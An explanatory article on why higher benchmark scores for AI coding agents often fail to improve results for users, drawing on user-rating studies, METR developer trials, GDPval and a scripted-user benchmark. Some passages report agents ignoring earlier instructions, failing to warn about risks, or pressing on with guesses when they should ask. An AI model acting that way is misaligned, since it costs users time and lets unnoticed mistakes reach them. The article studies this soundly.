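# Why better autonomous agents often fail to improve results for the people who use them

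## What does it mean for an agent's improvement to reach its user?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It opens and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. Researchers track the progress of agents mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that an agent attempts with no person involved. The share of tasks it completes is its solo score. SWE-bench, one of the best-known benchmarks, gives the agent a real bug report from an open-source software project, then runs the project's tests on the agent's changes.

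Agents' scores on tasks they do alone have risen fast, but their users have not always benefited as much. For example, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) found in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* that users rated a coding agent lower when it ran on GPT-5 than on Claude Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven code-related benchmarks the researchers checked. Most of the evidence on this question comes from software development, where agents are in heavy commercial use and benchmarks are plentiful. It is often unknown how far the findings apply to other kinds of work.

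### One delegated bug fix

Suppose a developer at an online shop learns that the checkout page applies a discount code twice when a customer reloads it. She sends the agent a short request, and some minutes later it returns edited files and a summary. She reads the changes, tests the page, perhaps asks for revisions, and then either merges the fix or discards it and repairs the bug herself.

A benchmark would record whether the fix passes the tests. The developer also cares how much of her time the job took and whether a mistake reached the live shop. The joint outcome is what a person and an agent achieve together, measured by the quality of the work, the person's time and the mistakes that get through. Transfer is the extent to which a rise in the agent's solo score becomes a rise in joint outcome. If next year's agent completes twenty more tasks in every hundred, but the developer's work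 takes her just as long and turns out no better, transfer is close to zero.

Much of the difficulty starts with the request, because the developer knows things that she did not type. For example, staff discounts should stack, the finance team reads the same table every night, and her colleagues gave up on a certain library two years ago. User context is what the user knows about goals, constraints, conventions and history that bears on the task. A task is underspecified when the request leaves out something the agent needs. The agent may then take the wrong approach, and its steerability is how well she can redirect it while it works. Steerability is hard to see in a pass rate, but researchers have begun to measure it in live use. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) reports that Agent Arena, a platform that compares agents in sessions with real users, tracks both the turns that needed no correction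 and the burden of repeated corrections.

A user's effort should count as part of the outcome because it varies so much. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) studied sessions in which people worked with language models on tasks such as planning a trip or analysing a table. It compared the quality of each result with the length of the interaction, counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The model's text counted half as much as the user's because people read faster than they write. Among finished travel plans in the top quality group, the weighted total ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a factor of about 70. Tokens measure effort only roughly, since they miss how hard somebody had to think, but scoring only the plan would treat the shortest and longest of these sessions as equal.

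### Three comparisons

Whether "AI helps" depends on what one compares it with, and the same people with the same tool can give different answers.

One option is to compare how well the developer does with the agent and without it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), calls an improvement over the person alone human augmentation. On average, across many kinds of work, people do better with AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later meta-analysis by the same group, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations over 1,955 measured effects, a medium-sized difference by statistical convention.

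Another way is to compare the pair with the agent alone, which shows whether the developer adds anything. When the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, researchers call it complementarity or synergy, and pairs usually don't achieve it. Across the 171 effects in *AutoAnalysis* that also had a result for the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the person and the AI by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies in both analyses, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job.

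An agent's improvement transfers to its user if the user gets better results working with the new agent than with the old one. For a developer fixing a bug, this means comparing how well the same developer would do on the same bug with each agent. Comparing the developer's results with and without AI isn't enough, because both agents can help by the same amount, in which case the upgrade adds nothing.

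Upgrading an AI can make its users' results worse. For *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues hired online workers to sort boxes into defective and sound with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and could instead take a sure answer that paid nothing. They couldn't judge the boxes unaided, but they could learn which kinds the AI got wrong, such as blue squares, and override it there. Halfway through 150 rounds, the experimenters switched to an AI that was right 85% of the time. Earnings rose when the new AI's mistakes fell on a narrower set of the same boxes, such as small blue squares. When it failed on boxes the old AI had handled correctly, earnings dropped below those of workers who had received no update, because people had to learn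 again when to trust it. The game is deliberately artificial and covers only single pieces of advice, but it shows that a team's performance depends partly on the person's knowledge of where the AI fails. Testing the AI alone doesn't measure that knowledge, and an update can make it obsolete.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) makes all three comparisons in one larger experiment, which randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work unaided or with one of thirteen language models. On analytical and writing tasks, expert graders scored assisted work higher than unaided work (4.34 against 3.52 out of 7), but lower than the strongest models' own unedited answers, which scored roughly 5 to 6. Stronger models did not raise the quality of assisted work, but people finished about 8% faster with each year of model progress, so part of the improvement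 reached users as saved time. Participants had a plain chat window with few tools, so the experiment is weaker evidence about agents that act for themselves. On tasks that needed many steps in outside software, the yearly time saving was too small to distinguish from zero.

### The cost of handing over a task

Time and quality can move separately, so it helps to put them in one unit. Counted in minutes, the expected cost of delegating a task is

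C = s + v + (1 − p)[d·f + (1 − d)·L]

where

- s is the time the person spends specifying the task, which includes passing on user context;
- v is the time spent checking the result. The verification burden is the time and attention a person spends deciding whether an agent's work is right, and v is the part of it that a clock can measure;
- p is the agent's success rate on this person's tasks;
- d is the detection rate, the share of the agent's mistakes that the person checking the work notices;
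- f is the time it takes to repair a mistake that the person has caught;
- L is the cost of a mistake that the person has missed, converted into minutes.

The developer spends s and v on every job. The agent gets the job wrong with probability 1 − p, and she then spends f if she notices the mistake or loses L if she does not. Overreliance means accepting an agent's work when it is wrong, which she does for a share 1 − d of its mistakes. She gains from delegating when C is lower than H, the time the job would take her alone.

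An example with invented numbers shows how the terms can offset each other. Fixing the discount bug by hand takes the developer an hour, so H = 60. Writing the request takes 5 minutes, and repairing a caught mistake takes 50. A missed mistake takes 200 minutes, mostly to trace the fault later and refund customers. The old agent succeeds half the time, and its work is quick to check. The new agent succeeds 80% of the time but makes larger changes, so checking takes twice as long and catches a smaller share of the mistakes.

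| | Old agent | New agent | New agent, if checking had stayed as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate p | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Checking time v | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Detection rate d | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected cost C | 47.5 | 47 | 28 |
| Saved against H | 12.5 | 13 | 32 |

The developer spends an average of 5 + 10 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200) = 47.5 minutes per job with the old agent and 5 + 20 + 0.2 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200) = 47 minutes with the new one. The new agent fails on one job in five instead of one in two, but it saves her only half a minute. If her checking time (v) and the share of mistakes she catches (d) had stayed the same, the average would have fallen to 28 minutes. Longer checking adds 10 minutes to that, and catching a smaller share of the mistakes adds 9. Mistakes also reach the live shop in 8 of every 100 jobs, up from 5, because she misses 40% of the new agent's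 failures and missed only 10% of the old agent's.

How the two agents compare depends heavily on L, the time lost to a missed mistake. The new agent takes less of the developer's time as long as L is below about 217 minutes. If a missed mistake takes up a full working day of 480 minutes, C is 61.5 minutes with the old agent and 69.4 with the new, and the developer should fix the bug herself whichever agent she has. On a throwaway prototype, where a missed mistake takes no more time than a caught one, C is 40 minutes with the old agent and 35 with the new. Even there, the higher success rate would have saved 15 minutes if checking had not taken 10 minutes longer.

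*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a closely related formula. In its model, a worker decides whether to delegate a task and how hard to check the result, and harder checking catches more mistakes at a rising cost. If the worker never fails when redoing a job by hand, the cost of delegating takes the same form as the one above, with no time for specifying and with f equal to the full time it takes to do the job.

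The table doesn't show that workers choose v and d themselves in the model. A small difference in a worker's skill at checking, or in how good the AI is, can move that worker from careful checking to none, or from manual work to full delegation. A more capable AI can also lower the quality of the work an employer receives, because workers who check badly now find it worthwhile to delegate jobs they did better themselves. This happens because the employer loses more from a failure than the worker does, even when the worker is neither careless nor too trusting of the AI. When both have the same stakes, the drop in quality disappears.

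Huang and colleagues' work is theoretical, and they call their use of real data an illustration, but it shows how the model's terms could be estimated. They took one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases and counted a reading as correct if it matched expert opinion on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was right in 44.7% of cases, a diagnostic AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%, at about two thirds of the usual time per case. Measuring only speed would have counted this as a success, even though the clinician was less accurate with the AI than without it. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's mistakes and spent nearly all of the remaining time on checking.

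### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the time a developer spends waiting. If the agent runs for twenty minutes, whether she loses time depends on whether she can do something useful meanwhile and then return to the task easily. The formula also treats each job separately. A developer running five agents has to check five results in the same working day, and she may not have time to check each one properly. Huang and colleagues add a time budget to their model, in which a tight budget leads workers to delegate more or check less.

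This also assumes that users don't learn. In practice, a person who uses one agent for months finds out where it fails, so d should rise and v should fall until an update makes some of that knowledge out of date, as happened to the workers sorting boxes. An estimate of C from the first week with a new agent could therefore understate the agent's eventual value.

The most serious gap is work that the person could not have done at all. A shop owner who cannot program has no H to compare with, and she can fix a mistake she catches only by asking the agent again. A better agent may give her a working checkout page when she would otherwise have none, and a formula that counts saved minutes will leave out most of that gain. It will also leave out some of the danger, since her detection rate may be very low.

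Finally, the formula includes wrong work that the person accepts but omits right work that the person rejects or spoils. Merali's participants did something like this when they handed in reports that graders liked less than the strongest models' unedited answers. This loss would grow as agents improve, because a better agent gives the person more correct work to spoil.

### OpenAI's review-time estimate

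OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes a calculation of the same kind that uses measured times. The paper introduces a benchmark whose tasks come from 44 occupations and include legal, financial and engineering work. Professionals compare a model's finished product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. An appendix estimates what the models could save if a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand if it is not good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, H is the expert's time for the job, and w, the win rate, is how often graders preferred the model's product.

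On average, the expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5, the best of the four OpenAI models in this calculation, won 39% of its comparisons. Counting only running time, it would be 90 times as fast as the expert. With one attempt, a review and any manual rework included, the process takes roughly 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. For GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the ratio was 0.87, so a professional would have lost time by trying it. Letting the model try repeatedly raises GPT-5's ratio to 1.39 but lowers GPT-4o's to 0.46, because each failed attempt requires another review and GPT-4o fails more often.

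In the terms used above, R is v, w is p, the repair time f equals H, and specifying the task takes no time. The detection rate is 1, since the reviewer recognises every product that falls short. M has no counterpart above, because Patwardhan and colleagues also count waiting time. Their treatment of review matters most for transfer. They took R from the time graders spent on each question and averaged it by task, so it is the same 109 minutes whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 did the work. With checking time and detection both fixed, each additional percentage point of win rate saves the professional about 4 minutes. This is the last column of the table, where an agent's improvement is assumed to reach the user in full. On these numbers, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5 saves about 104 minutes a task. To cancel that saving, reviewing GPT-5's work would have to take about 213 minutes, nearly twice as long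 as assumed.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When they asked a second group of experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost, about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", which suggests that professionals could often have fixed the work, whereas the formula has them start over. The estimate therefore understates the models' benefit by ignoring such fixes and overstates it by ignoring catastrophic mistakes. The balance between these errors will depend on the task, and will differ between a marketing slide and a diagnosis.

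Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, replaced the single review time with step-by-step estimates for each task. They had a language model play a worker doing the task with a chatbot, and estimated the normal time and the time saved for every step. Researchers call a script or language model that stands in for a user a simulated user. The method covers every occupation in the US government's occupational database, while GDPval covers under 5% of them. Wan and colleagues estimate that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations, but they didn't time any real workers, and they warn that this potential doesn't guarantee productivity gains.

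### Where a gain can disappear

Four mechanisms can keep an agent's higher solo score from improving its user's results, and each mainly affects one term of the formula. For example, checking takes longer as agents produce more, which raises v. The mistakes an improved agent still makes can also be harder to catch than the ones it no longer makes, which lowers d.

The relevant p is the success rate on the request as the developer wrote it, so an agent that goes ahead when it should ask lowers p. A solo score from fully specified tasks will tend to overstate p. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a "clarification spiral" in everyday coding, in which the agent builds on a wrong guess, the user rejects the result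 and explains more, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding.

The loss of knowledge between user and agent affects s. The developer can spend a few minutes writing down that the finance team reads the discount table every night, or she can leave it out and increase one of the other terms later. Writing it down takes just as long with a stronger model, and unless the fact is recorded somewhere the agent can look, the new agent will start without it, as the old one did.

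## Do people get better results when their agents score higher?

Few researchers have directly tested whether higher-scoring agents give people better results, which would mean giving similar people the same work, some with an old agent and others with a new one. Most have compared people who use AI with people who don't, or have measured a proxy for results, such as users' ratings or the amount of code they write.

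### Ratings from live sessions

Chen and colleagues made the largest comparison of older and newer models in everyday use. Their data cover more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people use through a website and that can run on different language models. They randomly assigned a version of the agent to each new conversation, so the people who got the new model did not differ systematically from those who got the old one. Users could rate the agent from one to five stars after each piece of work.

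Users rated only about 5% of sessions, which left 1,747 rated sessions to compare. Numbers this small can hide a real difference between two models, so the researchers developed a method called PULSE that also draws on the unrated sessions. They trained a statistical model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages, the kind of task, and whether the session ended with a push (sending the code to the project's shared copy). They then estimated average satisfaction with each version of the agent as

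S = Y + λ(U − P)

where

- Y is the average of the real ratings;
- U is the average predicted rating of the unrated sessions;
- P is the average predicted rating of the rated sessions;
- λ is a weight that depends on how closely the predictions follow the real ratings.

If the unrated sessions look worse than the rated ones, U is lower than P and the estimate drops below the average of the real ratings. Errors that push both sets of predictions up or down by the same amount cancel out. If the predictions were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the real ratings. The predictions were fairly weak, correlating at 0.29 with the real ratings, but they still narrowed the confidence intervals by about 40% on average. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same mix, but users who gave ratings had sent noticeably more messages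 than users who didn't.

The researchers tested two upgrades and changed only the language model. Satisfaction rose by 5.86% when the agent moved from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test, satisfaction fell by 7.83% when the agent moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper's appendix gives slightly smaller changes of 5.0% (95% confidence interval 2.0% to 8.1%) and −6.9% (−11.6% to −2.1%). With only the real ratings, the fall with GPT-5 still showed, but the interval for the rise included zero, so the evidence for the rise depends on the predicted ratings.

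Across seven code-related benchmarks, Sonnet 4 improved on its predecessor by 5.3% on average, and GPT-5 improved on Sonnet 4 by 14.5%. Yet users' ratings rose with Sonnet 4 and fell with GPT-5. To see where ratings and benchmark scores diverged, the researchers paired each benchmark with the live sessions most like it.

| Kind of work | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4: ratings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4: benchmark | Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Sonnet 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
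|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | +24.2% | +22.8% | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Repairing failed automated checks | +20.0% | −4.4% | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +15.7% | +12.4% | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Fixing underspecified issues | +14.1% | +9.7% | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | +11.6% | 0.0% | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1% | +2.3% | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6% | −5.5% | −17.9% | +19.0% |

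Users rated Sonnet 4 above its predecessor on all seven kinds of work, including the two where it did worse on the benchmark. With GPT-5, ratings rose for writing tests, repairing failed checks and fixing issues in an existing codebase. They fell for underspecified issues, research and code written from scratch, although GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4 by 14.6% to 19.0% on the matching benchmarks. This may be because a test can show whether a bug fix worked, while the value of a new program depends largely on what the user had in mind. Some of these figures may rest on as few as 35 ratings, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

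The paper also reports a correlation coefficient between ratings and benchmarks. For the move to Sonnet 4, it is 0.66. For the move to GPT-5, it is −0.18 in the table and −0.11 in the text, but the seven pairs of figures in the table give about +0.30. With only seven pairs, any of these values could easily arise by chance, so the coefficient can't support the abstract's claim of an "anti-correlation" between Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The overall fall in ratings is much better evidence that GPT-5's higher scores didn't benefit these users.

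Users also sent GPT-5 fewer messages in the rated sessions, an average of 13.5 compared with 19.2 for Sonnet 4, and 45% of sessions included a push, down from 61%. Chen and colleagues think users gave up sooner. A language model that checked users' messages for signs of failure flagged misunderstood requests in 18% of GPT-5 sessions, compared with 28% for Sonnet 4, and unfinished work in 35%, compared with 46%. These lower rates may not mean GPT-5 did better work, because users who give up early leave fewer complaints to find. The drop in pushes is harder to explain if GPT-5's work was better.

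Satisfaction is still only a rough guide to the joint outcome. The correlation between ratings and pushes was just 0.12, and a user may give five stars to code with a mistake nobody has noticed yet. Ratings also don't measure how long the job took. Most users contributed only one session, so the study largely captures first impressions, and people might have got more out of GPT-5 once they got used to it.

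### Two trials of developers' speed

Timing people's work avoids some of these problems. METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, timed experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, most of which took an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

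The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. Any study that asks people how much an agent helps them could contain the same kind of error. METR presents the slowdown as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, where developers worked on code they already knew well.

The trial doesn't compare two agents, but a follow-up with newer tools makes it more useful. METR (2026) began this second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and collected more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

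Taken at face value, the returning developers' results mean that a job that takes an hour without AI would have taken about 71 minutes with AI in the first trial and about 49 minutes in the second. Better models may explain part of the change, but the developers had also had more practice, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out whole tasks instead of suggesting lines, became much more common during 2025. The two trials can't separate these possible causes.

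METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than the estimate from its second trial, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from it. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 without it.

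As an invented example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 60% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, or 27% overall. If she submits only the six to a trial, because she fears having to do the other four by hand, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks she submits. The problem grows as agents improve, because developers give up more by working without a better agent.

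The tasks that did enter the trial provide some evidence for this. A reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If developers could partly predict where AI would help, the tasks they withheld for that reason would probably have shown larger savings than the ones they submitted.

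Other problems make the result hard to interpret in either direction. Some developers left tasks unfinished when working without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, the finished ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI, or that they now chose different kinds of tasks to suit what agents do well. Time saved on a task that nobody would otherwise have done may be worth very little.

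METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", while calling this type of trial unreliable. The claim of acceleration is stronger than the two intervals alone support. It rests partly on the reasoning about missing tasks and on what participants told the researchers, so it is a plausible judgement rather than a measured effect.

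### The same task with an older and a newer model

Giving everyone the same task avoids the selection problem, because participants can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that did this. The pilot randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster.

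People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is a direct test of whether better agents improve people's results, and the gain was large.

The task suited a comparison of agents, though, because participants could check whether a change helped quickly and fairly reliably by running the script and timing it. In the cost formula, v is low and d is high for both models, so a more capable agent can easily lead to a better result. The developer with the discount bug has a harder job, because a test can pass even if the change breaks the finance team's nightly report. The pilot covers a single task, and the note had less review than METR gives its full research posts. The pilot shows that better agents can improve users' results, but not how often they do in ordinary work.

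Technical workers also report growing benefits. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. When the wording was the same for each date, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

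When asked about speed, respondents gave a median answer of 3 times. The survey's designers expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value, because people can use AI to do unimportant things quickly. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of weeks, without improving the project much. Studies that count only hours saved will therefore tend to overstate the gain.

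There are good reasons to doubt these estimates. Respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, which fell within the first developer trial, when developers took longer with AI but thought they were faster. The two studies had different participants and measures, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make retrospective estimates harder to trust. The sample was also far from random, and only about 2% of the people emailed replied. The researchers examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. They could inspect public work for two of them and were confident that both had overstated the value. METR staff, who know the earlier trial best, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

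### A scripted user

Researchers can also keep the user the same and change only the agent. In *REALCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 101 tasks, including software engineering and data analysis, for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Each agent attempted every task in two ways. In the solo version, it received the full specification at the start. In the interactive version, it started with an incomplete request, and a simulated user supplied the rest as the work went on, corrected the agent, changed requirements and decided whether to approve risky actions. A language model played this user from a fixed script. Both versions used the same automatic check of whether the final result was right.

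The researchers tested 33 configurations, combining 11 models with three scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps). Across all 33, the mean pass rate was almost the same with and without a user, at 47.0% in the interactive version and 46.8% in the solo version. But in the 11 configurations that used Claude Code as the scaffold, adding the user changed 17.9% of runs from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure.

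The paper's abstract gives the average score of the best configuration as 49.2%, but the introduction gives it as 52.7%. The results table supports 49.2%, though as an average for Claude Opus 5 across three scaffolds rather than the score of a single configuration. It averages nine figures, which are the model's solo pass rate, interactive pass rate and a stricter joint score in each scaffold. The 52.7% figure doesn't appear in the table. The highest pass rates were 65.4% solo and 62.4% with the scripted user.

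The similar averages show that the scripted user added little, not that higher solo scores fail to help users. The paper's figures suggest that a better agent usually does better with a user too. Across the 33 configurations, the correlation between solo and interactive pass rates is about 0.79, and a configuration that scored ten points higher alone scored about nine points higher, on average, with the scripted user. The two weakest models account for much of this relationship. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.55 and the nine-point difference to about five.

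In two pairs of successive models from the same maker, the newer model's improvement when working alone carried over more or less in full to working with the user. Averaged over the three scaffolds, Claude Opus 5 scored 7.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 when working alone and 6.4 points higher with the user. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 6.6 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash when working alone and 11.6 points higher with the user.

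Comparing different makers' models can give the opposite answer. In the Codex scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 58.5% of the tasks alone, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max passed 45.5%. With the scripted user, Qwen3.8 Max rose to 61.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped to 49.5%, so someone choosing by solo score would have picked the model that did worse with the user. Liu and colleagues found that models whose scores fell tended to continue with partial information, while models whose scores rose asked for clarification and used corrections.

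The researchers also scored how well each agent worked with the user, for example whether it kept to earlier instructions and warned about risks. They multiplied this by the interactive pass rate to get the joint score, which never exceeded 37.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell to 8.5% in the Codex scaffold. The scores are low partly because marking was strict. An agent earned nothing for a type of situation unless it handled every aspect of it correctly in at least three quarters of the tasks where it came up. Even so, 91% of the successful interactive runs failed at least one applicable check, so agents often reached the correct final result while behaving in ways a real user might have objected to.

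The scripted user had to give the agent the whole specification by the end and was not allowed to say whether the agent's work was right. A real developer would leave more of the specification out and give more feedback. The agent therefore got the same information as in the solo version, only later, and the user could not point out mistakes, which helps to explain why adding the user didn't raise the average pass rate. The interactive runs were also longer for every model in every category of task, and some of that extra length would have taken up a human user's time and attention.

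### Code written and software released

Records of developers' output cover far more people than trials do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), developers with AI tools wrote much more code, but the amount of software they released increased much less.

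IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that with agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests (proposals to add a change to a project) by 65%, and software releases by 20%. So the average pull request contained about five times as much code as before, and each release included about 1.4 times as many pull requests. The researchers found similar gaps for autocomplete tools, which only suggest code as the developer types, and attributed the gaps to human bottlenecks later in the process.

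The lines-of-code figure is a poor measure of output because an agent can write long code where a person would write short code. Releases are closer to what users of the software receive, and a 20% increase would be substantial in most industries. But a team can put more into each release without publishing more often, which a release count would not capture. The study is also observational. Developers who adopt agents may be starting new projects or have more time for coding, which would raise their output even without the tools.

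A study of more than 700 software companies found that agents had an even smaller effect on finished work. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed 300 million work events from these companies between 2021 and March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and requests to merge code by 23%. The rates at which teams closed issues (individual tasks) and epics (large features) did not change by a statistically significant amount, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks. Code review took longer, which may have held up much of the extra code.

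Both studies follow the adoption of AI tools and do not compare weaker agents with stronger ones. They show that large gains in writing code can lead to only small gains in finished software, or none that the data can detect. Gains from agents that only write more code would probably shrink in the same way, but gains from agents that write code that is easier to approve might not.

AI companies have the best access to data on successive agents, and some now publish figures about their own staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents working alone on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. When researchers were asked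 what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This suggests that they find the agents very valuable, though a hypothetical trade is weak evidence of how much more they get done.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an investigation of results at Anthropic by the nonprofit that ran the developer trials (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). The investigators estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If that is right, at least one group of expert users is getting large gains from better agents. However, a company's progress also depends on computing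 power and staff, and the published report leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks, which would show where agents' extra work gets held up.

### Upgrades from one maker and switches between makers

In four comparisons of an older agent with a newer one from the same maker, some or all of the gain carried over. Claude Sonnet 4 replaced another Claude model in the live ratings, Fable 5 was compared with an earlier Claude model on the script-speed task, and successive Claude models and successive DeepSeek models were compared with the scripted user. The two clearest reversals, GPT-5 against Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol against Qwen3.8 Max, involved models from different makers.

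One plausible reason is that makers may differ in how they train models to ask questions, explain their work and accept correction, which a solo score doesn't measure. Successive models from one maker would then tend to differ mainly in capability, which the score does measure. Another is that users may have learned the habits of their previous model, like the box-sorting workers who lost money when an update changed where the AI failed. That can't explain the reversal with the scripted user, who has learned no habits. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since there are only six cases and none of the studies was designed to test it.

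The strongest evidence that higher scores don't lead to better results for users comes from GPT-5 in live use, but it covers satisfaction and code pushes, not time or mistakes. The evidence that users get at least some of the benefit comes from the move to Sonnet 4, the script-speed pilot and the scripted-user pass rates. Each measures a different, incomplete part of what users and agents achieve together. The two developer trials also suggest some benefit, but the speed-up could come from practice or new kinds of tools as much as from better models. The GitHub and company data, the survey and OpenAI's success rates can't answer the question, because none of them compares what the same kind of user achieves with a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring agent.

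## Why does checking an agent's work take longer as agents do more?

People give stronger agents bigger jobs, and bigger jobs produce more work to check. This raises v, the cost formula's term for the time a person spends checking. On the same job, a stronger agent doesn't have to raise v, and cleaner work may even be quicker to check.

Suppose the developer's first agent fixes the discount bug by changing a dozen lines in one function. A later agent fixes it by changing 400 lines across ten functions, because it also reworks how the shop stores a customer's basket. She now has more code to read and more decisions to understand. For example, the new code ties the discount to the customer's session instead of the order, and she has to work out why the agent made that choice before she can judge it.

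The parts can also affect each other. Three changed functions form 3 pairs and ten form 45, since n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In most pairs, the two functions won't affect each other, but she has to look to find that out. The new code also interacts with code that the agent didn't change, such as the finance team's nightly report.

When an agent produces a script or a derivation, the model does most of the work, but the person checking it has to work out what it should do, compare each step with that, and decide whether each difference is harmless or a mistake. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, call this imbalance "verification asymmetry". They are writing about scientists who hand literature searches, coding and analysis to agents, but the argument applies to any delegated work. Checking takes more effort as the work gets longer and as more steps depend on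 earlier ones, because a checker who skips a step can miss an error that later steps build on. Someone who writes 400 lines of code herself does the same reasoning along the way, so she already understands most of it when she finishes.

Feng and Liu go further and claim that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one. They give no measurements, and the available ones don't support the claim as a general rule. In OpenAI's GDPval data, reviewing a model's attempt took experts about 27% as long as doing the task. But those experts were judging whether a finished product was good enough, and finding a hidden fault could take much longer. Their claim is more plausible for an experiment in which test data may have leaked into the training data than for a slide deck.

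Even at 27%, checking limits how much a better agent can help. If checking always takes a fraction c of the time the job would take by hand, a person can work at most 1/c times as fast as alone, even with an agent that never fails and a request that takes no time to write. For c = 0.27, that limit is 3.7 times. GPT-5's estimated speed-up in the same data was only 1.12 times, so better agents still have plenty of room to help. Going beyond 3.7 would require people to check faster or stop checking.

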